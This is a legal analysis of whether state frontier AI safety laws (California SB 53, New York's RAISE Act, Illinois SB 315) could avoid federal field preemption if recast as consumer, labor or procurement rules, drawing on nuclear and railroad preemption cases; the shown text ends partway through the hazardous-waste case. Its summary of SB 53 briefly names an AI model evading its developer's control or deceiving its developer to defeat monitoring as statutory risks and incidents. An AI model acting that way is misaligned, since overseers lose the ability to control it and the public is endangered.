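# Framing state frontier AI laws as consumer, labor or procurement rules to avoid federal field preemption

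## What the state laws require and what a federal safety field would be

State frontier AI laws require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to a state office. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. Congress could displace all three by reserving regulation of these models' safety to the federal government, as it has done with nuclear plant safety. A state that wanted to keep its law might then try reframing it. The state could defend the existing text as serving an aim other than safety, such as informing consumers, protecting employees or spending public money carefully, or it could rewrite the text to serve that aim. Congress had not reserved the field by early December 2026, so any assessment of reframing assumes a hypothetical federal statute.

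### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), sorts the Supreme Court's cases into express and implied preemption, and divides implied preemption into conflict and field preemption.

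In express preemption, Congress writes a clause stating which state laws a federal statute overrides. Heflin (2023), in *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*, gives the example of the 1974 federal employee benefits statute, which supersedes state laws insofar as they "relate to any employee benefit plan". Heflin calls that clause unusually broad. Congress can also add a savings clause, which lists state laws that the statute leaves in force.

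Conflict preemption can apply even when the federal statute has no preemption clause. It arises when nobody can obey both laws at once, or when the state law obstructs a federal aim. The Supreme Court illustrated the first situation with a federal rule against selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state rule against selling those with less than 8%, which together would prevent a grower from lawfully selling any avocado. For the second, Adkins and colleagues cite *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Court blocked state-law claims over a car without a driver's airbag because federal regulators had wanted carmakers to choose among several kinds of restraint.

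Field preemption goes further, since it removes every state rule in the reserved area, even one that agrees with federal law. The standard example is the registration of noncitizens. In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), the Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that made noncitizens register with the state, pay a fee and carry a card, when they already had to register with the federal government. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), it struck down a state law that made it a state crime to break the federal rule on carrying registration papers, even though the law added only a second penalty and no new duty. A state therefore could not save a frontier AI law in an occupied field by showing that developers can satisfy both it and the federal law with the same paperwork.

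Where Congress has not announced a field, a court has to work one out from the statute. *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947) supplies the two usual routes. Federal regulation may be so pervasive that a court can reasonably conclude Congress left the states no room to add to it, or the federal interest may be so dominant that the court assumes state law has no place. The evidence in *Rice* itself was fairly plain: Congress had amended the Warehouse Act to make the Secretary of Agriculture's powers over federally licensed grain warehouses "exclusive". Heflin lists further questions that courts weigh:

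- whether the area is traditionally a federal one
- whether Congress meant to end double regulation
- whether state rules would get in the way of the federal scheme
- whether the state has an important, traditional interest of its own

The two primers differ on how much the volume of federal rules proves about preemption. Heflin writes that comprehensive legislation is often enough to supplant state authority. Adkins and colleagues report that the Supreme Court has rejected that inference, in specific holdings, because Congress and agencies often write intricate rules without meaning to regulate alone. They also cite a 1997 dissent in which Justice Thomas observed that the Court had frequently refused to find field preemption without statutory language requiring it. Courts also sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' historic powers over health and safety, though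 the Supreme Court applies this presumption unevenly. A court seems unlikely to infer a frontier safety field from a thin federal disclosure law. If such a field is created, Congress will more probably do it through explicit statutory language.

Even when federal law preempts a field, states can still regulate outside it. States could not regulate the registration of noncitizens, but in *De Canas v. Bica* (1976) the Court upheld a California ban on employing noncitizens without lawful residence, because federal immigration law at the time had no rules on who could be employed. In *Oneok v. Learjet* (2015), state antitrust claims against gas pipelines survived in part because antitrust law applies to all businesses, not just gas companies.

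The boundary of a preempted field can also depend on why the state acts. The federal nuclear statute defines its field by purpose, leaving states free to regulate for reasons other than protection against radiation hazards. The field of locomotive equipment is defined by subject, so the state's reason is irrelevant. Congress could define a frontier safety field either way, by reserving protection against catastrophic risk from frontier models or by reserving disclosure and incident reporting by frontier developers. Reframing a state law would help far more under the first wording than under the second.

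### California's SB 53

California's law is the oldest of the three. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The law covers frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

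Most of the duties turn on one defined term, "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
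- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The state sets no technical safety standard, but it can fine a developer for not following its own framework, so the law requires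 more than disclosure.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Much like a product label, the basic report lists the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with the company's website and contact details. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what they removed and why. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it.

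Other information goes to the state alone. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set themselves. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovery. Four kinds of event count:

- tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury
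- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office gives the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated report on incidents each year.

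The whistleblower rights protect covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent these employees from reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the transparency rules. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates. An employee who sues and wins can recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence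 that it would have taken the same action anyway.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers must provide the basic transparency report and the incident reports but don't face that fine if they fail to.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment replacing its text on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), puts the act in article 44-B of the General Business Law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the official codification, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026).

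New York's definitions, framework and transparency report follow California's almost word for word, but its deadline for incident reports differs. Under New York's law, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, and that office can write rules, including rules that add reporting or publication duties.

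New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that identifies its owners and contact people. The developer must also pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day. For violations of the main duties, the penalty is up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one. The act has no whistleblower section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version also omits the outside audits in earlier drafts.

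Illinois restored both in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Capitol News Illinois quoted him as saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as the third state law on the same template.

Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect in stages, beginning January 1, 2027. The disclosure statement requirement and whistleblower rights start on that date, as does the duty to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The duty to have a framework starts on January 1, 2028. Yearly audits by an independent third party start on the same date or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is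 later. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The penalties match New York's.

The Illinois act has a whistleblower section for covered employees, which is close to California's but lacks the provisions on attorney's fees and burden of proof. It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar all employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith.

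### Where the safety aim appears in the text

SB 53 adds sections to three California codes. A lawyer arguing that a duty is really a business rule or an employment rule would cite its place in the codes as one of the first pieces of evidence, but the wording of most of the duties weakens that argument. The table shows where each duty is located and how it is worded.

| Duty in SB 53 | Place in the California codes | Link to catastrophic risk |
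|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Business and Professions Code 22757.12(a)–(b) | The definition of the framework, and several of its ten topics |
| Basic transparency report | Business and Professions Code 22757.12(c)(1) | None |
| Additional summaries by large developers | Business and Professions Code 22757.12(c)(2) | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Business and Professions Code 22757.12(d) | The only subject of the summaries |
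| Ban on false or misleading statements | Business and Professions Code 22757.12(e) | Statements about catastrophic risk, or about the framework |
| Incident reports | Business and Professions Code 22757.13(c) | Two of the four kinds of incident; the other two require death or injury |
| Whistleblower rights | Labor Code 1107–1107.2 | The chapter title, and the danger an employee may report |
| Civil penalties | Business and Professions Code 22757.15 | Through the duties they enforce |

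The table omits the Government Code section, 11546.8, because that section places no duty on developers. It sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and becomes operative only if the legislature funds it. SB 53 sets no terms for what the state buys, so imposing these duties through procurement would require entirely new text.

A judge could find the safety aim in the law's text, without committee reports or floor speeches. Deleting "catastrophic risk" would leave the internal-use summaries with no subject and the framework with very little content. The basic transparency report is the clear exception. None of its seven items mentions danger, and it would read naturally as a consumer disclosure, but it also contains the least safety information of anything in the law.

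Two other provisions make it harder to deny that SB 53 is aimed at catastrophic risk. The first overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that concern frontier developers' "management of catastrophic risk". The legislature used that phrase to describe the area it was taking over from local governments, and it sounds much like the field Congress might take over from the states. The second lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's, but only if the federal rule is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Treating the state and federal rules as interchangeable helps California against a claim of conflict, since a developer could satisfy both governments with one report. But it doesn't help against field preemption, and a challenger could cite it as an admission that the state duty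 is also meant to address catastrophic risk.

The findings at the start of SB 53 give some support to a different account of its purpose, since they refer to consumer protection, competition and public trust. But they also state that the act "aims to address" catastrophic risk, and they justify incident reporting by citing threats to public safety. New York's findings combine the same aims in similar wording. The legislative history would add little support for the different account if a court consulted it, because a California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as relying on transparency "as the means of ensuring safety and accountability".

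### No federal field yet

No federal statute occupied the field of frontier AI safety in early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on November 29, describes three main federal moves against state AI laws over the previous year: a presidential order, legislative recommendations from the White House, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission had put out for comment. Congress had enacted none of them, and the FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House of Representatives, had not become law.

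The executive order President Trump signed on December 11, 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* points out that the order does not itself displace any state law. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the order does not purport to, and that a president generally could not do so alone.

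Heflin explains that a federal agency can occupy a field by regulation, but only where Congress has delegated the power to regulate that field extensively. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) found no such delegation to the president for state AI rules. The task force can still challenge particular state laws on other grounds, but a win would strike down only the challenged law, without preempting the field.

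Under its final provisions, California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and if a court invalidates one provision, the others remain in force. A court facing a new federal safety statute could therefore consider each duty separately, and might keep the whistleblower rights while striking down the framework requirement. For each duty, the questions would be whether a different stated aim, either argued in a lawyer's brief or written into the statute, would keep it in force, and whether the surviving version would have the same practical effect.

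## Nuclear power laws: when a state's economic aim was accepted

Nuclear safety is a field defined by purpose, so a state's reason for passing a law can decide whether the law is preempted. Until 1954, the federal government held a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under federal licenses, and put a federal agency, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in charge of radiation safety. States kept their existing powers over electric utilities. In 1959, Congress amended the act to list the activities that the agency had to keep under its own control, including the construction and operation of reactors and the disposal of hazardous radioactive material. The amendment also has a savings clause that leaves states free to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

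States have relied on that clause to defend laws that blocked nuclear projects for what they said were economic reasons, with mixed results. In the most recent case, a judge accepted the state's economic aim but still struck down the law.

### California's halt to new reactors

A 1976 California law bars the certification of new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. No such technology existed then, and Heflin notes that none existed in 2023 either, so the law has worked as a moratorium.

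Two utilities sued, and California replied that its concern was cost. Reactor operators kept spent fuel in pools designed for short-term storage, and some 8,000 metric tons had built up by the time the Supreme Court ruled. If a pool filled up, the operator might have to shut down the reactor, which made nuclear power an unpredictable and possibly very expensive source of electricity.

In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), Justice White, writing for seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court, accepted California's explanation that its nuclear power law had an economic aim. He relied partly on a report by the state assembly committee that had proposed the law, which called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". The law's design also supported California's account, because it left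 the federal government to judge whether a disposal method was safe and required only that an approved method exist.

The utilities gave several reasons to doubt the economic aim, and White answered each:

- The halt would end once a disposal technology existed, whatever the technology cost. White replied that nobody could estimate the cost until the federal government chose a method.
- A state worried about economics would also have stopped its utilities from building nuclear plants in other states. White saw no sign that any California utility planned to.
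- California already had a utilities commission that could reject a plant on economic grounds. White thought the legislature could make the same judgment once, for all plants.
- The halt grew out of Proposition 15, a ballot measure that cited harm to California's land and people. Voters had rejected that measure, and White refused to let its history count against a different law.

White admitted that this evidence could support more than one reading, but he declined to search for California's "true motive". He wrote that a collective motive is hard to establish because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. He also thought the search would be pointless, because a state could already stop nuclear construction by refusing each proposed plant a certificate on economic grounds. If states misused that power, he wrote, it was up to Congress to respond.

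The ruling gave states less room than its result might suggest. White wrote that a halt based on safety concerns would fall "squarely within the prohibited field". He added that a state could not regulate how companies build or operate a reactor, even for nonsafety reasons. He also wrote that Minnesota's earlier attempt to limit radioactive discharges from nuclear plants was within the federal field. California's law survived because it governed whether to build a plant, a decision that states had long made for every kind of power plant.

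Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, would have gone further and let a state refuse nuclear power for any reason, including fear of a meltdown. He thought Congress had reserved to the federal government only the question of how to build and run a plant safely. On that view, California would have needed no economic justification. The other seven justices disagreed, so after 1983 a state that wanted to block a reactor had good reason to give an economic one.

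### Vermont's attempt to close a reactor

Vermont tried to use the same argument against a plant that was already running. The NRC had licensed the Vermont Yankee reactor for 40 years in 1972 and renewed the license for another 20 in March 2011. But two state statutes barred the plant from operating past March 21, 2012 without the legislature's permission. Vermont told the courts that it wanted a more diverse and renewable power supply and cheaper electricity.

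In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that neither aim had to involve radiation safety. But as Heflin recounts, the court then compared both aims with the way Vermont bought its electricity:

- On diversity, the plant supplied only a third of the state's power, and Vermont's utilities were already free to buy from other sources. The state could also order them to build renewable plants.
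- On price, Vermont Yankee sold its power on an open wholesale market, where utilities could choose the cheapest seller.

Vermont also said it feared having to pay to dismantle the plant. The court rejected that concern because the NRC already required operators to plan and set aside money for the work.

Closing the plant would therefore have done little for any of the stated aims, and the legislative record pointed to a different one. Judge Kenneth Karas (2025), in *Holtec International v. The State of New York*, quotes some of the remarks the Second Circuit found there. One was "Okay, let's find another word for safety". In another, the speaker acknowledged that only federal officials were allowed to consider safety and added that "we carefully don't use that word here". Courts usually give individual speeches little weight, so a few such remarks might not have been enough to invalidate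 the statutes. But the Second Circuit found that they were part of a consistent effort by the people who drafted and passed the laws to hide the real aim behind statements they thought would satisfy *Pacific Gas*. It concluded that radiation safety was the primary purpose and that federal law preempted both statutes.

The Second Circuit reasoned that if courts always accepted a state's stated aim, a legislature could escape almost any federal law by publishing a report that named some other interest. That concern applies directly to reframing AI laws, since a state could easily rewrite the findings at the front of a statute. Under the Vermont ruling, courts test such findings by asking whether the law would do much for the stated aim and whether the legislators' own words are consistent with it.

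### Virginia's uranium ban

Six years later, the Supreme Court limited when courts ask about motive. *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) concerned the largest known uranium deposit in the United States, at Coles Hill in Virginia. The state had banned uranium mining soon after the deposit's discovery in the 1970s. After mining, workers mill the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake and store the leftover material, called tailings, usually at the same site. The Atomic Energy Act covers milling and tailings, but everyone in the case agreed that it doesn't cover mining. Companies that wanted to mine the deposit argued that Virginia's concern with mining safety was a pretext and that the state had banned mining because it feared radiation from the later steps.

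Virginia won six to three, but without a majority opinion. Justice Gorsuch wrote the lead opinion for three justices, Justice Ginsburg wrote a concurrence for three, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote a dissent for three.

Gorsuch and Ginsburg agreed that the Court did not need to examine Virginia's motive, because the state had regulated an activity that Congress left outside the act. Gorsuch also criticized inquiries into motive more generally. He suggested that *Pacific Gas* may have given state purposes more weight than the act allows, and warned that a legislature's intent is hard to determine in practice. Ginsburg, whose concurrence supplied the votes he needed for a majority, refused to join that discussion. She wrote that a court might properly consider a state's purpose when its law addresses an activity that the federal government closely regulates for nuclear safety.

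Courts may therefore still ask why a state passed a law, but only if the law falls within the core of the federal field. Outside the core, six justices would uphold a state law without asking about motive. Karas reads the decision the same way and takes the core to be the activities that Congress listed in 1959.

Under *Virginia Uranium*, a court has to ask what activity a law regulates before it asks about the law's aim, so some state laws will survive at that first step without being reframed. An AI counterpart to the mining ban might be a state limit on building data centers, passed by legislators who fear what developers will train there. If Congress reserved only model safety for federal regulation, *Virginia Uranium* would help the state even if the legislators had stated those fears openly.

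### New York's ban on discharges into the Hudson

The Hudson River case is the closest of the four to what a state might attempt with an AI law, because New York's legislators wrote their statute with the preemption cases in mind. Holtec International owns the closed Indian Point nuclear plant in Buchanan, New York, and is dismantling it. The work leaves water containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that treatment can't practically remove. The plant had released such water into the Hudson while it operated, and Holtec planned to continue under its NRC licenses. The estimated dose from the liquid discharges was about a thousandth of the 25-millirem safety limit.

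In February 2023, State Senator Peter Harckham introduced a bill to ban radioactive discharges into any of the state's waters. His supporting memo mentioned the economy, but it began with the drinking water of more than 100,000 people and warned of a health risk. In May he introduced a different bill, with a memo about jobs, property values and development along the Hudson. That bill became law in August, making it unlawful to discharge "any radiological substance into the Hudson River" when decommissioning a nuclear plant. Its findings cite only economic harm, which is no longer offset by the local benefits a plant brings while it is open.

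Holtec challenged the law in federal court, where Karas applied two tests. Under the first, federal law preempts a state law that regulates a core activity if the state acted for the purpose of nuclear safety. Under the second, which the Supreme Court announced in *English v. General Electric* (1990), federal law preempts a state law, whatever its purpose, if the law has a "direct and substantial effect" on the radiation safety decisions of those who build or run nuclear facilities.

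New York's law passed the purpose test. Disposing of this water requires an NRC license, which made it a core activity and justified an inquiry into motive. Holtec relied on Harckham's first bill, but Karas gave it no weight, for much the same reason that White had disregarded Proposition 15. He looked mainly at what the two sponsors had said in debate. Both had repeatedly described the bill as an economic measure, and Harckham had acknowledged that the federal government controlled the health question. They had also conceded that the economic harm would come from the public's fear of radiation. Karas called it "a close call" but decided that New York's legislators, unlike Vermont's, had not been hiding a safety aim and had been trying to "thread a needle" that they believed the Supreme Court had left for them in 1983.

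The law then failed the effect test. New York argued that Holtec had other ways to get rid of the water, all of them safe. In the Senate, Harckham had mentioned mixing it with clay and hauling it away, storing it in tanks, and letting it evaporate. Karas answered that Holtec didn't have to show that the ban made anyone less safe or left it without options. The ban took away a disposal method that federal rules accepted, so Holtec would have to investigate the alternatives, choose one, check it against NRC rules and carry it out. That was enough of an effect on Holtec's safety decisions.

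The judge accepted the state's economic aim as genuine, but the ban was still preempted because its text directly controlled what a nuclear company could do with radioactive material. No findings could change that. The ban also began with the words "To the extent not subject to preemption by federal law", but this did not save it. SB 53 has a similar clause.

Other courts have applied the effect test to laws with even less connection to radiation. Karas cites a Minnesota case in which a federal court held that the act preempted a worker's claim under the state's disability discrimination law. The plant operator regarded the worker as having an alcohol problem, and the law would have forced the operator to choose between liability and giving him unrestricted access to protected areas. In another case, Vermont required payments into a clean energy fund as a condition of building a storage facility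 for spent fuel. A federal appeals court reasoned that the expense could deter a utility from building a facility that federal law encouraged.

New York has appealed to the Second Circuit (Goldberg, 2025, *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*), the court that decided the Vermont Yankee case. As of June 23, 2026, the court had not heard oral arguments, according to Engineering News-Record's *Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict*. New York has at least one serious argument, which is that neither of the two opinions that decided *Virginia Uranium* directly addressed the effect test. Karas kept the test because the Supreme Court had not overruled it. If the Second Circuit dropped or narrowed it, a sincere economic aim would protect a state law much better than it does now.

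### The rule for reframing

A plausible non-safety aim can save a state law from preemption if the law stays outside the core of a field defined by purpose, as California's decision about whether to build reactors did. Such an aim probably can't save a law whose text regulates the hazard itself. The stated aim matters most for laws in between, which touch a core activity without controlling it closely, and courts will check whether these laws really serve that aim.

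The nuclear cases are an imperfect guide to a federal AI statute. White accepted California's stated economic aim partly because states could already block any nuclear plant by refusing it a certificate. States don't certify frontier models, so a court would have less reason to call an inquiry into motive pointless. The effect test comes from decisions about the Atomic Energy Act, and courts might not apply it to a different law. A federal AI statute might also have no savings clause based on purpose, in which case most of this reasoning wouldn't apply.

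### The rule applied to SB 53

If Congress copied the nuclear model, it would put a federal agency in charge of protecting the public against catastrophic risk from frontier models and let states regulate for other purposes. California would presumably start by defending SB 53 as written.

California's best argument would come from *Pacific Gas*. The 1976 law left the safety of waste disposal to the federal government and required only that an approved method exist. SB 53 likewise leaves the choice of safeguards to each large developer, which can change them if it publishes the change. California could argue that SB 53 is about whether customers and the public can rely on what these companies tell them. The act's consumer findings would support that, and under the 1983 ruling a court shouldn't look for a hidden motive when the stated one is plausible.

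A developer challenging the law could answer that the act's findings and definitions openly name catastrophic risk. Courts have struck down nuclear laws on this kind of evidence. Heflin describes a 2004 case in which a court struck down Utah's rules on storing spent fuel because the statute itself expressed concern for the health and welfare of Utah's citizens and the state offered no evidence of another rationale. In 2008, an appeals court struck down a Washington State nuclear waste law after giving great weight to the law's policy section and structure. California is in a somewhat better position than Utah was because SB 53's findings also name other aims.

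The challenger could then argue that SB 53 affects how a large developer makes safety decisions, because it requires the developer to choose thresholds and mitigations and then follow them. If having to investigate, choose and check a disposal method was a direct and substantial effect in Holtec's case, having to do much the same for a frontier model looks like one too. California would reply that SB 53 doesn't ban anything, whereas New York banned a disposal method that federal rules accepted.

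The challenger has the stronger argument on the framework and the summaries of risk from internal use. The text of both is about the hazard that Congress would have reserved, and the framework also binds the company's conduct. But a court could accept a consumer aim for the basic transparency report without ignoring any of its wording.

California could instead rewrite the law, removing "catastrophic risk" and adding findings about consumers. The New York case is somewhat encouraging, because Karas didn't hold the abandoned health bill against the economic one. But the health bill never passed, and neither did Proposition 15. SB 53 is enacted law, so a challenger could compare the old and new versions and ask what had changed besides the vocabulary. The sponsors would do better to openly acknowledge the federal government's role, as Harckham did, than to avoid the word "safety", as Vermont's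 legislators did. Even then, the new law would have the same weakness as the Hudson ban if it still required developers to plan for weapons misuse and loss of control, so California would have to change what developers must do.

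## Locomotive and hazardous-waste laws: when the state's aim made no difference

When a federal field is defined by subject instead of purpose, a state law in that field is preempted even if its aim is sincere and unrelated to the federal one. In the standard example, which involved railroads, two states lost even though the Supreme Court accepted the purposes they gave for their laws.

### Cab curtains and firebox doors

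In 1923, Wisconsin required railroads to use curtains between November 15 and April 1 to close the gap between a locomotive's cab and its tender, the car that carries fuel and water. Most railroads already used their own curtains, but snow still blew in and soaked the crews' clothes, which put the men at risk of serious illness. A year later, Georgia required firebox doors that a fireman could open with his foot, which reduced his exposure to heat, cold and the glare of the fire. Railroads sued in both states, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided the cases together in *Napier v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad Company* (1926).

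The federal statute was the Boiler Inspection Act, which covered only boilers when Congress passed it in 1911. Congress extended it in 1915 to the whole locomotive and tender. The Interstate Commerce Commission, then the federal railroad regulator, had required whistles, headlights, cab lights and many other devices, but it had never issued an order on cab curtains or on a particular type of firebox door.

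Justice Brandeis, writing for the Court, agreed with the states that both devices were mainly for the health and comfort of the crews. He also assumed that the devices didn't physically conflict with any federal requirement and would interfere with interstate commerce only incidentally. The states argued that the federal rules prevented accidents and the state rules prevented sickness, so the two governments were dealing with different evils. They wanted the limits of the federal field to depend on a law's aim, regardless of the physical thing it affected.

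Brandeis rejected this because both sets of rules regulated locomotive equipment. Congress had given the commission general power over the design, construction and material of every part, and he inferred from the breadth of that power that Congress meant to occupy the field. Federal law therefore displaced the state requirements "however commendable or however different their purpose".

He also doubted that the states' aim was really separate from the federal one. He reasoned that a healthier crew is also safer, so the commission could have ordered curtains and firebox doors itself. This reasoning makes it hard for states to avoid preemption when the federal power is broad, because the agency can often connect a state's aim to its own. A federal AI safety agency might argue that customers who know a model's weaknesses are less likely to use it dangerously, so consumer information is part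 of its safety work.

The commission's failure to act didn't help the states either. Brandeis wrote that the power remained federal even when unused, and that anyone who wanted better protection for crews should apply to the commission. A state can therefore lose a rule in an occupied field without a federal rule replacing it. If Congress similarly reserved the publication of model test results to a federal agency, state publication duties could lapse even if the agency never required developers to publish anything.

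### A warning about asbestos

A state could argue that transparency laws don't regulate the product because they mostly require companies to provide information. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products Corp.* (2012), under the same railroad statute, by then called the Locomotive Inspection Act.

George Corson worked for a railroad from 1947 to 1974, fitting brake shoes on locomotives and stripping insulation from their boilers. In 2005, doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. He and his wife sued 59 defendants under state law, and the executor of his estate, Gloria Kurns, took his place after he died. The claims against the companies that had supplied the parts were that the parts were defective because they contained asbestos, and that the companies had failed to warn workers about the asbestos or tell them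 how to handle it safely.

Justice Thomas, writing for six justices, held that federal law preempted both claims. The design claim was an easy case under *Napier*. Corson's side argued that the failure-to-warn claim concerned missing information, not the design or manufacture of locomotives. Thomas answered that such a claim treats the product itself as unlawfully dangerous unless it comes with adequate warnings, so the claim is still about the equipment. He added in a footnote that the threat of liability would inevitably influence a manufacturer's choice of design, which in his view gave the duty to warn a "direct and substantial effect" on the equipment.

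Thomas took that phrase from *English*, a nuclear case. New York's Hudson River ban later failed the test that came from the same case. A state defending an AI law therefore can't assume that courts will apply the effect test only to nuclear power.

Corson's side also tried several other ways out of the field:

- The danger arose in repair shops, while the federal act dealt with locomotives in use on the line. The federal government supported this argument, but Thomas found no such distinction in *Napier*.
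- The suit was against manufacturers, and the act had regulated only railroads when Corson was exposed. Thomas replied that a railroad's right to use federally acceptable parts would mean nothing if a state could stop companies from making them.
- The claims rested on judge-made law and sought damages. Thomas replied that having to pay damages can govern a company's conduct as effectively as a regulation.
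- A 1970 railroad safety statute let states regulate a subject until the federal government covered it. Thomas held that the newer statute supplemented the older one and left its field intact.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Breyer, agreed about the design claim but would have let the warning claim proceed. She read *Napier* as reserving the physical makeup of locomotives for federal regulation, and a warning does not change that makeup. The companies could have put instructions in their equipment manuals or made sure repair shops posted signs, and Corson could then have worn a mask while handling the same parts. The companies acknowledged that the claim might not literally require any change to a locomotive.

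She thought the majority's argument about influence would cover too many laws. Wage laws, workplace safety standards and tax credits for green technology might all influence how manufacturers build locomotives, but not every law with some imaginable influence falls within the field. She also did not accept that the influence would always be large, since a warning might cost little compared with the value of keeping an existing design.

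Justice Kagan joined the majority but put the test differently, asking what the federal agency could have done. An agency that could ban the brake shoes could also allow them on the condition that somebody warned the workers, so the power to require a warning belonged to the federal government. It didn't matter to her whether the warning was engraved on the part or posted on the workshop wall.

California would want a court to follow Sotomayor, since SB 53's transparency report doesn't change a model, just as a sign on the workshop wall doesn't change a brake shoe. But her argument got only three votes. California could instead try to distinguish the majority's reasoning. Thomas relied on a product liability rule that a missing warning makes the product defective, whereas a duty to publish a model's intended uses or test results doesn't imply that anything is wrong with the model. That distinction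 seems fair, but it wouldn't satisfy Kagan's test if Congress had given a federal agency the power to require the same publication.

Doubts about *Napier* itself could help the states. Kagan called it "an anachronism" because the 1926 Court had inferred an entire field from a statute that merely gave an agency power over the subject, and she doubted that the Court would decide the case the same way today. The three dissenters had similar doubts. These doubts concern how much evidence a court needs before it finds a field. None of the four justices suggested that the states' concern for health should have saved their laws, so the doubts would be of little use to California if Congress expressly reserved the subject.

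### Illinois's licenses for hazardous-waste workers

SB 53's findings mention consumers and competition as well as catastrophic risk, so California might argue that a law with several aims should survive if some of them are permitted. Illinois made a similar argument to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992).

In 1988, Illinois passed two acts that required licenses for laborers and crane operators at certain hazardous-waste sites. The stated purpose of each act was to promote job safety and protect "life, limb and property". At oral argument, the state's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that growing awareness of the danger to the public and the environment had prompted both acts.

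The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) basic training rule already required these workers to have 40 hours of instruction and three days of supervised field experience. Illinois required at least 40 hours of training within the state, a written exam and a yearly refresher course. Crane operators also needed 4,000 hours of experience, or about 500 working days.

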